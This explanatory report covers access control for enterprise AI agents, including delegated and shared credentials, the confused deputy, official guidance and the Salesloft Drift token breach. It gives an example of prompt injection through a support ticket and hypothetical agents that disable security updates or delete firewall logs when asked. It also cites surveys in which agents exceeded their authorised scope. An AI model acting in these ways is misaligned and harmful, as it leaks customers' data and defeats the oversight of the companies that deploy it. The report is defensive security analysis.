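# Access control for enterprise AI agents: privileges, tools, memory and tenant isolation

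## How an AI agent gets access to company systems

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or delete what. For most of its history, it dealt with people and with programs that did the same job the same way every day. An AI agent fits neither category well, because it is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal described in ordinary language. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases, browsers and document stores, and for each connection somebody has to decide what the agent may do and with whose permission.

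A tool is a function that an AI model can call, for example to run a search, query a database or send an email. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that call tools in a loop, using each result to pick the next action. Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents discover and call tools that servers offer. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on other systems.

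### One support ticket, step by step

A hypothetical company sells invoicing software to 4,000 small businesses. Each business is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation that shares a service with others, and all of their data is in the same database. Dana, who works in customer support, opens a ticket from a customer who complains of being charged twice. She asks the company's AI support agent to draft a reply. The agent can read tickets, look up customer accounts and save drafts, but only Dana can send them.

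Dana signed in that morning with her own password, so her request reaches the agent application under her identity. The application then combines the company's standing instructions, Dana's request, the ticket and a description of each tool into the text the model will work on. It sends this text to the model with the application's own key, which is used to bill for the model and isn't tied to Dana or to customer records.

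The model outputs a tool call, which contains the name of a tool (here the account lookup) and some arguments (here an account number). The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", which is accurate at this step. The call is only text. It contains no proof of Dana's identity, and the account number is whatever the model generated from the text in its context.

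In the Model Context Protocol, a client program outside the model sends the model's requests to a connector, the component that links an agent to an outside service and holds the credential for it. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. If the agent needs a customer's account to write a reply, for example, the connector sends the request to the database with its credential. The database checks the credential and returns the account, which is added to the text the model reads. The model writes the reply, and a second tool call saves it by the same route.

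So Dana's identity controls access at the start of the path, and the application's own key controls it in the middle. At the database, where the harm would happen, only the connector's credential determines access.

### Whose credential the connector holds

An agent with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, acts as itself. Delegated access ties the agent to a named user and limits it to what that user may do.

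Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains delegation with a user called Alice who opens a file through an app. The app needs a scope (the set of actions and data that a credential permits) that includes reading files, and Alice needs the right to read that file. If the file is in somebody else's drive and Alice has no right to read it, the call fails even though the app has the scope. An agent with delegated access can therefore do only what both its scope and the user's rights allow. If Dana may read and edit 120 customer accounts and the scope of an agent acting for her covers only reading, the agent can read all 120 accounts but edit none.

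A service account's access is not also limited by the permissions of a signed-in user. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* gives the example of a script with permission to send mail. Once an administrator grants that permission, the script can send mail as any user in the organisation, unless the administrator adds further limits. Microsoft advises using this kind of access only where the job needs it, such as a backup of many people's messages or a task that runs at night with nobody signed in.

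In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, the person who builds an agent can leave their own credentials in its tools, so everyone who uses the agent works with the builder's access. Microsoft warns that a user might then retrieve information that only the builder may see, but it enables this option by default, alongside the safer one that asks each user to sign in. If an administrator switches off builder credentials, agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because there is no user to sign in.

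The choice also affects accountability. If every request reaches the database under one service account, the database's log shows the same name for the whole support department. Microsoft now offers separate identities for agents, so that logs can show whether an agent or a person acted. A separate identity doesn't limit access by itself, though, because the agent can still have broad rights of its own or use a user's delegated rights.

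### Proving identity and granting permission

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that requester may do what it asks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding paper of the field, includes both terms in its glossary. An agent can authenticate with a valid, current token and still not be authorised to open the account it has requested.

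Surapani and colleagues conclude that an agent's decision to call a tool is a proposal, which another part of the system has to authorise. The enforcement point is the place outside the model where a program checks a requested action and allows or refuses it. In Dana's company, it could be in the application (before the call leaves), the connector or the database. Many databases offer row-level security, which decides, for each row, whether the current user may see or change it. A query for all accounts would then return only Dana's 120 rows. This works only if the database can identify the request as Dana's. If the connector logs in with one service account for everybody and passes on no information about the person, the database can't distinguish between users.

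Instructing or training a language model to respect access limits does not guarantee that it will, because the model can give different outputs for the same input and nobody can yet prove that it will always enforce a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a hardware protection. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and then refuse, every time, to run it as code, so engineers can rely on that refusal when they build other defences. A guard that refuses correctly 99 times in 100 is not reliable enough for this, because an attacker can keep trying until it fails.

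### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out as a design principle, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It is easy to apply to ordinary software. For example, an app that only needs to list a user's chats should request the scope for listing chats, not the one for reading messages.

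An agent's task changes from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user asking a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in the comment box, but could not access the rest of GitLab and the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. A phone app's developer can choose its permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things, but nobody can write the exact list for an agent before the request arrives.

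A program with more authority than a request warrants can do damage when it carries out that request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early example involving a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, and the operators had given it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had lent the compiler his own authority to write the output, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler's own permission covered the billing file. The billing information was lost.

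A confused deputy is a trusted program that somebody induces to use its authority for a person who lacks it. Hardy did not blame the line of code that wrote the output, which was correct until somebody added the licence. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use. The first fix let programs switch explicitly between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file. He would have none for the billing file, so he could not ask the compiler to overwrite it.

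### Why prompt injection brings the problem back

The support agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It works for Dana with whatever authority the connector has, and it reads text from strangers. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose an outsider sends support a ticket that steers the model into looking up another customer's account. The connector's credential permits the lookup, and the agent puts that customer's details in a draft addressed to the outsider. This can happen even when every component works as its makers intended and every authentication check passes.

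Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers have largely fixed. In this attack, someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can stop it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that no such fix may ever exist for language models. Dana's request and the stranger's message reach the model in a single stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be changed to declare whose authority it was using, but a model has no reliable way to tell whose words it is acting on. Baig, Gillani and colleagues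 (2026) state this argument formally in *The Stochastic Deputy*.

Developers can partly defend against these attacks by training models to rank their operator's instructions above anything in a document, marking outside text as data, or running a detector over incoming messages. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but advises suspicion of any product that claims to stop them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents are useful partly because they act on instructions they find along the way. A customer who asks for a corrected invoice has put an instruction in a ticket, and a support agent that never saw such instructions couldn't do its job. An honest request differs from an attack in where it came from and how far it goes beyond the writer's own affairs, which is a matter of permissions.

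David C therefore emphasizes limits outside the model and cites a rule of thumb from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a model processing one customer's ticket should have access only to that customer's account.

### What one hostile ticket could reach

An agent's blast radius is the most harm it can do with its access if it is mistaken or manipulated. The figures below are invented. Suppose the database holds 50 contact records for each of the 4,000 customers, or 200,000 in all, and Dana looks after 120 customers.

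| Credential in the connector | Customers in reach | Records in reach | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator key | 4,000 (100%) | 200,000 | Read, change or delete anything in the database |
| Dana's own access | 120 (3%) | 6,000 | Read and edit her customers' records |
| Access to the ticket's account only | 1 (0.025%) | 50 | Read one account, save one draft |

The model, the ticket and the attack are the same in every row. Suppose that attackers send 300 hostile tickets in a year and a very good detector stops 99% of them, so three get through. If the agent has the administrator key, one of those three is enough to expose or delete all 200,000 records. If it can access only a single account for each ticket, the three together expose at most 150 records, all from the accounts the attackers used to send the tickets.

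Dana's own access is a large improvement on the key, but it still covers everything Dana's job allows. If a manager with rights over every account uses the same agent, the access in the middle row becomes nearly as broad as that in the top row. A person also gets through only a few accounts an hour, while an agent with the same rights could read all 120 in minutes.

Even the narrowest credential protects customers only if the account number comes from the ticketing system's own record of who wrote in. If it comes from the text of the message, an attacker can choose the account. Somebody who has taken over a customer's mailbox will still receive that customer's data unless Dana notices something odd in the draft. Some legitimate questions, such as whether a billing fault has hit other customers as well, can't be answered from one account, so the support staff themselves will ask for wider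 access.

Security teams most often refuse five designs, and official guidance warns against the broad access that runs through them:

- A shared connector holds one standing, all-powerful credential and uses it for everybody who talks to the agent.
- A raw database tool lets the model write its own queries and run them on live data.
- An unrestricted browser agent clicks and types inside an employee's logged-in accounts, with every power those accounts have.
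- Persistent memory, the information an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones, can carry restricted data into conversations with people who may not see it.
- A search index shared between customers keeps several tenants' documents in one store, where a single missing filter is enough to show one customer another's files.

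## What governments and companies tell organisations not to deploy

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Much of it concerns access. It recommends never giving an AI agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance has no legal force.

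### Five classes of risk

The agencies divide the risks of agents into five classes:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's.
- Design and configuration risks come from decisions at set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in a way its owner didn't intend. An agent whose goal is to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
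- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. One faulty agent can pass a wrong answer to others, which treat it as true.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents share a task, such as approving payments, and the logs are too fragmented to show which one caused a mistake.

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an invented procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid friction, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, gains access to everything the agent can use. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions. A review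 that rated each tool separately would have missed the danger, because the tool was low-risk on its own and its compromise mattered only because of the agent's privileges.

The agencies' example of a behaviour risk is a patching agent that installs software updates on company devices and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it, in one request, to install a patch and delete the firewall logs, and it does both. This looks more like a permissions failure than a behaviour problem, since the agent did only what its access allowed. If it had been limited to the insider's own permissions, it couldn't have deleted the logs. The agencies' remedies also limit access, by running agents where they can't write to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

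Their example of a design risk is close to Dana's case in the previous section. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. Its owner adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions, so it can make account changes that should need a fresh check. The attacker also reaches the billing and refund agents, because they run in the same poorly separated environment.

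### The agencies' limits

The agencies therefore want a central policy service to verify identity and permission for every request. Suppose Dana's manager moves one of her accounts to another team at noon. An agent that loaded Dana's permissions at nine could still open that account in the afternoon unless each request is checked against her current permissions.

Agents must not change their own privileges, and they may pass authority to other agents only with approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials that expire when the job is complete. The agencies warn against long-lived keys and keys shared by several agents, because an attacker who steals one can pose as a trusted agent.

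A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, including system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk work, but they also set out approval rules for high-stakes actions and recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Organisations that followed the low-risk advice strictly would have little need for those approval rules. The agencies probably mean that organisations should start with low-risk work and stay near it until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They consider current tests so incomplete that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". They also suggest looking at alternatives for repetitive tasks, including dropping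 a low-value process altogether.

### What OpenAI would allow

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, accepts agents for much more consequential work than the agencies would. OpenAI sells agents and has a commercial interest in their wide adoption, but it agrees with the agencies on many of the controls. It advises against long-lived or shared credentials and recommends limits that still hold when the model is mistaken or manipulated.

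Its main example is an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription for signing documents is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The supplier may be approved and the amount within the agent's limit, so a check on either would let the payment through. OpenAI still treats the renewal as outside the task, because signing a contract has legal consequences for the company. Under its design, the agent can pay routine invoices but must escalate new commitments.

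OpenAI also defines an agent's maximum completed effect as the most serious result it can produce before something independent of it has to make a decision. For Dana's agent, this is a saved draft, because Dana decides whether to send it. But in a similar example, OpenAI notes that approving the message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route. A company therefore has to limit both what the agent reads and what it can send.

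OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The check doesn't always have to be a person. For example, the payment system can enforce a spending limit, but OpenAI wants that limit to be a firm rule. It warns against relying only on a second AI model's opinion to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. This is arguably stricter than what the agencies suggest, which is approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, with a person added for high-stakes ones. If those agents all read the same hostile text, it could mislead all of them.

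The two documents differ most over which work an agent may do at all. Suppose Dana's support agent has the narrowest credential, which lets it read one account and save one draft. It still handles a customer's billing records, which most companies would class as sensitive, so the agencies' rule would exclude this work. OpenAI's approach would allow it because the database limits what the agent can read and Dana checks the reply before it goes out.

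The main question is whether companies can trust the limits outside the model. The agencies doubt that anyone can yet validate a whole agent system. OpenAI advises companies to test those limits by feeding the agent hostile content and confirming that the affected system still blocks the action. This is easier than validating the whole system because a database rule is predictable. OpenAI's position is therefore reasonable for companies that have built and tested such limits, but others would be safer following the agencies' rule.

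OpenAI also argues for allowing more on practical grounds, because controls that get in the way of legitimate work push employees towards tools with less oversight. The agencies, by contrast, put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

### The five designs and the OWASP list

Neither document is organised around the five designs that security teams most often refuse. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for AI agents in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduce the ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and link six of them to named incidents or attacks to show that the risks are not theoretical.

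Three entries matter most for access control. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes ASI02 as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, and ASI03 as agents reusing, escalating or leaking credentials and access they have inherited. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI06 as attackers planting false information in an agent's memory or document store to influence later sessions. The table shows how the five designs fit these entries and ASI01, which covers hostile content that changes an agent's goal.

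| Refused design | Closest entries | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, all-powerful connector | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Close: the agent inherits a credential that reaches far beyond its task |
| Raw database tool | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Close: the tool is legitimate, and the harm comes from the query the model writes |
| Unrestricted browser agent | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, with ASI02 and ASI03 | Close, across three entries: a web page redirects the agent, which then acts through the employee's accounts |
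| Persistent memory over restricted data | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | Partial: the entry covers false information going in, while the refusal concerns true information coming out |
| Search index shared between customers | ASI06 and ASI03 | Weak: the usual failure is a missing filter between customers |

The last two rows matter for a company that uses the list as a checklist. It could satisfy ASI06 by inspecting everything that enters an agent's memory and still have an agent that repeats salary data to the wrong colleague. Leaks between customers may have no entry of their own because they can happen in any shared online service, whether or not it uses agents. OpenAI's guide covers these cases better. It lists disclosure of sensitive data separately from poisoned memory, and it recommends isolating persistent memory so that harmful content can't spread between tasks or users.

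### How common these practices are

Most organisations don't publish their internal rules on agents. Published restrictions include outside advice, such as the agencies' guidance and the research firm Gartner's recommendation that companies block AI browsers for now. Evidence of what companies do in practice comes largely from surveys, many of which security vendors paid for.

Three surveys are most relevant to the practices that the agencies warn against. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Delinea (2026), which sells identity security software, published another in September. The third is Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), with fieldwork by the consultancy Enterprise Management Associates (EMA).

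| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | Aembit, which sells access management for agents and co-wrote the questions | 228 IT and security professionals, online, in January 2026 | 43% said an agent typically acts under a shared or generic service account |
| Delinea | Delinea | 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, at organisations of 500 or more people that use AI | 42% had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ends |
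| Cequence Security | Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations of 1,000 or more people | 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access |

The 43% is a share of respondents, not of agents. Baron lists five answers to the question, and they add up to 174%, so respondents could choose several. Of the respondents, 52% chose an application or workload identity, and 36% chose a dedicated identity for the agent. On a separate question about what typically determines an agent's access, where the answers add up to about 100%, only 11% chose a shared or generic account. Shared accounts therefore seem to be common without being the main arrangement in most companies. The sample also included people who don't use agents (18%).

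The same survey's summary misleadingly reports that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" what agents do from what people do. The 68% is everyone except the 32% who can distinguish them *very* clearly, so it includes any that gave a more modest answer.

Delinea's 42% figure concerns credentials that remain active after the work ends. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations remove permissions on a schedule, some leave them in place until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tool. The agencies want credentials to expire when the job ends. An unused agent can still hold a working key, and Cequence Security reports that companies have paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, many without removing the credentials. Cequence sells a remedy for this problem, so its account calls for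 some caution, but it is plausible that abandoned agents keep their access.

TechInformed reports that the 65% in the Cequence survey combines the 29% of respondents who had an incident with measurable impact and the 36% who had a near miss that somebody caught in time. The 29% is about 59 organisations. The survey also included companies that were still evaluating agents, and these companies may have had few opportunities for an agent to go wrong.

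Other surveys give higher figures because they measure different things. Delinea found that 87% of IT leaders reported an AI tool or agent going beyond its intended scope to reach sensitive data in the past year, but this includes suspected cases. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* reports that about three quarters of these cases were confirmed, which would be roughly 65% of the sample. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Zenity, only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. All these figures come from survey answers rather than inspections of the companies' systems, and they don't measure the share of agents that misbehave.

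Differences in wording may also explain why two surveys of company policy got such different results. Delinea reports that 99.7% of organisations have a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents can access, while the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 31% had formally adopted a policy on using agents. A general data policy that mentions AI could count in the first survey but not in the second.

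The surveys agree more closely on enforcement. EMA found that 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempts an action, and Delinea found that about 51% check AI access against policy in real time. In Baron's survey, 32% used runtime checks for high-impact or sensitive actions. OpenAI's more permissive approach depends on these checks, so roughly half to two thirds of organisations don't appear to meet its conditions. In the EMA survey, 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access.

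In a separate Delinea survey of 2,250 employees outside IT, 76% said they had bypassed the required approval process for using AI. This supports OpenAI's warning about controls that get in the way of work, although the figure doesn't measure how often they did so or distinguish agents from ordinary chatbots.

The agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk work has more support in practice. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* covers a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by the vendor Token Security. In that survey, 53% of organisations let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and required human review for riskier ones, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. Similarly, an earlier Gartner (2025) survey of 360 IT application leaders, conducted in May and June 2025, found that 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents.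 But human review depends on somebody noticing that an agent has gone too far, and only 11% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey automatically blocked actions outside an agent's scope.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting an AI system's access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they chose their two main controls, explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, picked by about a quarter of respondents. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor, says this is because a new agent's permissions are hard to define and nobody wants to break the workflow that made it useful. Companies postpone the restrictions until they understand the agent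 better, but in his experience they rarely reach that point.

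## A shared connector with standing access: the Salesloft Drift breach

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, talks to potential customers on companies' websites. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases, and Drift stored the credentials for those connections. In August 2025, attackers stole these credentials and used them to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The credentials worked without the agent, so the attackers didn't have to manipulate its model.

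### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft traced the attack to its account on GitHub, a code-storage service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers had access to the account between March and June 2025, when they downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. When CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared the following month, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or took the tokens.

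Google's report on the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the exports from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers copied records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to AWS and Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded from this that they mainly wanted credentials for further break-ins.

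On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google widened its warning on 28 August after finding that the attackers had also used Drift's email integration to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift, for any service, as compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This is an upper estimate, though it is often given as the number of victims. CyberScoop describes the 700 as customers the attackers targeted, and at least one of them, the identity software company Okta, lost nothing. Nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were affected.

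### Why nobody had to log in

Drift's connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one application access another without being given a user's password. An administrator signs in once and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues an access token, which Drift sends with each request, and a refresh token, which Drift uses to get a new access token when the old one expires, so the connection can last for months without anybody signing in again.

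Passwords and second factors, such as a code sent to a phone, protect only the moment of approval, and the attackers arrived long after that. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that OAuth tokens bypass multi-factor authentication and outlast ordinary sessions. Most such tokens also work for whoever presents them, so Salesforce answered the attackers' requests because the tokens were valid. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes similar thefts through Salesforce integrations, which often looked like the integration's normal activity and set off none of the usual sign-in alerts.

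Each customer had approved its own connection, so each token opened only one company's Salesforce account. But Drift served all of its customers from one platform and kept their tokens there, so anyone who got into that store could reach every company with a token in it. Sam Curry, chief information security officer at the security company Zscaler, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. Those reviews could not make the customers' risks independent, because all the customers relied on the same store.

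### Three customers with stolen tokens

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, used Drift to let visitors to its site contact it. Cloudflare (2025) published a day-by-day account of what the attackers did with its token. They first logged in on 12 August and listed every type of record in its Salesforce account, then spent the next two days studying how its support team worked. On 17 August, they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

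Salesloft cut the connection on 20 August, three days after the export, and Cloudflare first heard about the problem on 23 August. Revoking the token limited further harm but couldn't recover the exported data.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had pasted them in. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its API tokens, which are credentials that programs use to manage a customer's Cloudflare services. It found no suspicious activity linked to the tokens and replaced them all. If the attackers had used the tokens before then, the theft at Drift could have spread to companies that had never used Drift.

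The token's access also looks far too broad for its purpose. A website chat agent might need to add a contact or open a support case, but it's hard to see why it would need to export cases in bulk. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the access it needs and never to use administrator accounts for suppliers.

Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen but valid token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempts failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network. This explanation is convincing because the failed attempts in Okta's logs matched the attack indicators that Google published, though Okta sells security products and has an interest in presenting itself as an example.

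Other Drift customers could have done the same. Salesforce offers this restriction, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that, before the attack, Salesloft had declared the addresses Drift used. That post says the set-up "shouldn't be as hard as it sounds". Two months earlier, however, Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that it could take days or weeks of testing and investigation. Many online services don't offer the restriction, so even Okta can't apply it everywhere.

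Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security. It planned to retire the token by the end of August, after making sure that nothing still depended on it. In the meantime, the attackers used the token to steal customers' contact details, licence information and the text of some support cases. Zscaler revoked the token as soon as Salesforce alerted it, a week after the thefts had ended. Cancelling a product doesn't remove its access, and a cautious handover period can leave a powerful credential active after the customer has stopped using the product.

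### Similar thefts in 2026

The closest parallel is a breach in May 2026 at Composio, which supplies the connectors that link AI agents to other applications. According to Composio (2026), the attackers first gained a foothold in an internal AI tool that monitored the company's systems and reported connector failures. Through that tool, they gained elevated access to the automated system that repairs connectors, and they eventually ran their own code in the environment where Composio carries out customers' tool calls. An agent's privileges were part of the attackers' route, much as in the agencies' hypothetical example of the procurement agent, whereas Drift's chat agent played no part in the Drift breach.

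Composio listed 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and a few to other services. These were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it had well over a million in total. A temporary store that the attackers probably reached also contained 5,241 API keys, which customers' software uses to call Composio.

Composio's clean-up shows how hard it is to withdraw access after a breach at a connector supplier. The company deleted every API key created before late on 22 May, which stopped customers' software from working until they replaced their keys. It could not revoke some connections, which it said were under 5% of the total, so customers had to revoke them directly with the connected services. It also warned that deleting a connection in Composio doesn't necessarily cancel the token at the connected service. It restricted existing keys to the network addresses each customer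 had used in the two weeks before the breach, which caused some legitimate requests from new addresses to fail.

In June 2026, attackers broke into Klue, a company that gathers information on its clients' competitors. They used an old test credential that was no longer needed but still active, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), which summarises findings by the security company Huntress. They added code to Klue's system to collect customers' OAuth tokens. Microsoft says the attackers then searched and exported data from customers' Salesforce accounts, as in the earlier thefts. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that some leading security vendors were among the affected customers.

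Several other breaches involved credentials held by a supplier:

- In late 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Okta puts the number of organisations exposed at over 200, and says that the same controls protected it again.
- In a breach disclosed in April 2026, attackers used OAuth tokens from the AI tool Context.ai to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, as Trend Micro describes.
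- OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, confirmed a breach in October 2026 of a service that stores teams' keys for AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the attackers entered through an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The breach affected 1.4% of the service's users.

Zscaler's token, Klue's test credential and OpenCode's old system were all either no longer needed or being retired. Companies can close these routes without new technology, but somebody has to keep a list of what still has access and check that removal worked.

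### One powerful account for a whole company

A company can create a similar weakness without any supplier by connecting an agent to its database through a service account with very broad access. Every employee's request then runs under that account, so anyone who can message the agent can indirectly use the account's access without stealing a credential.

A shared connector adds the most access for people who are allowed to see the least. If the support agent at the invoicing company from the first section uses a connector with the administrator key, the agent can reach all 4,000 customers. Dana, who may see 120 customers, gains access to 3,880 more. A contractor who may see five gains 3,995, and the finance director, who may see all of them, gains none.

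Even without bad intentions, the contractor might ask which customers usually pay late, expecting an answer about his five, and the agent could search all 4,000. The application could filter the results by user, but a single mistake in its filter would remove the only barrier, because the database would answer any query from that account.

The shared account also makes it harder to trace who did what, because the database log shows the same name for everyone. If 30 employees use the agent in an hour and someone exports the customer list, investigators would have to match the time of the export against the application's own log, if it kept one. Even then, two employees may have made similar requests in the same minute. Microsoft warns that logs may show which tool an agent called without showing who authorised the call or under what role. It recommends recording the agent's identity, the role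 it used, the user it acted for and an identifier that links each step from the request to the database.

Sharing a key also makes it harder to cut off access. If five agents use the same key and an attacker takes over one of them, the company can cancel the key and stop all five, or leave it active while it investigates. Drift customers were better off in this one respect, because the Drift connection had its own account. Google could tell them to look for unusual activity by that account, and Cloudflare could disable it.

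### Agents that carry their maker's credentials

Low-code platforms let employees without programming experience build agents for their colleagues. As the first section explained, the maker of a Copilot Studio agent can leave their own credentials in its tools, so everybody who uses the agent works with the maker's access. This accidentally turns a real person's account into a powerful shared one.

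Suppose Priya, who works in human resources, builds an agent to answer questions about holiday allowances. She connects it to a folder with her own sign-in and shares it with 600 colleagues. The folder also contains salary reviews. If a colleague asks the agent what a team leader earns, it may find the answer there, even though the colleague couldn't open the reviews.

The log would show that Priya opened the salary review, which is arguably worse than showing a service account because it points investigators to the wrong person. The agent's access also changes when hers does. If she is promoted and can open disciplinary files, the agent may be able to open them for all 600 colleagues, although nobody has changed the agent. If she leaves and IT closes her account, the agent stops working, which gives the company a reason to keep a former employee's account open.

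If administrators switch off maker credentials, an agent can open only what its user may open, but agents that run unattended stop working. A company could keep those agents running by first finding them and giving each one its own account with a narrow role. Leaving maker credentials on for everybody to preserve a few overnight jobs would be a poor choice, since most of the risk comes from agents that have a user present.

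### Why companies keep shared accounts

Shared accounts are common, and some are justified. An accounting system from the 1990s may offer one login for programs and no way to identify the person behind a request. Replacing it could cost far more than the agent saves. An overnight job that reconciles payments has no user to act for, so it needs its own account.

Other reasons are weaker. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent broad read access because it's quick, then want the agent to fix the problems it finds. They add broad write access instead of redesigning the role, and nobody revisits the role once the agent works. Suppliers also sell convenience. After its own breach, Composio introduced a product that it advertises as giving every agent on a team access to its company's apps "through a single connection".

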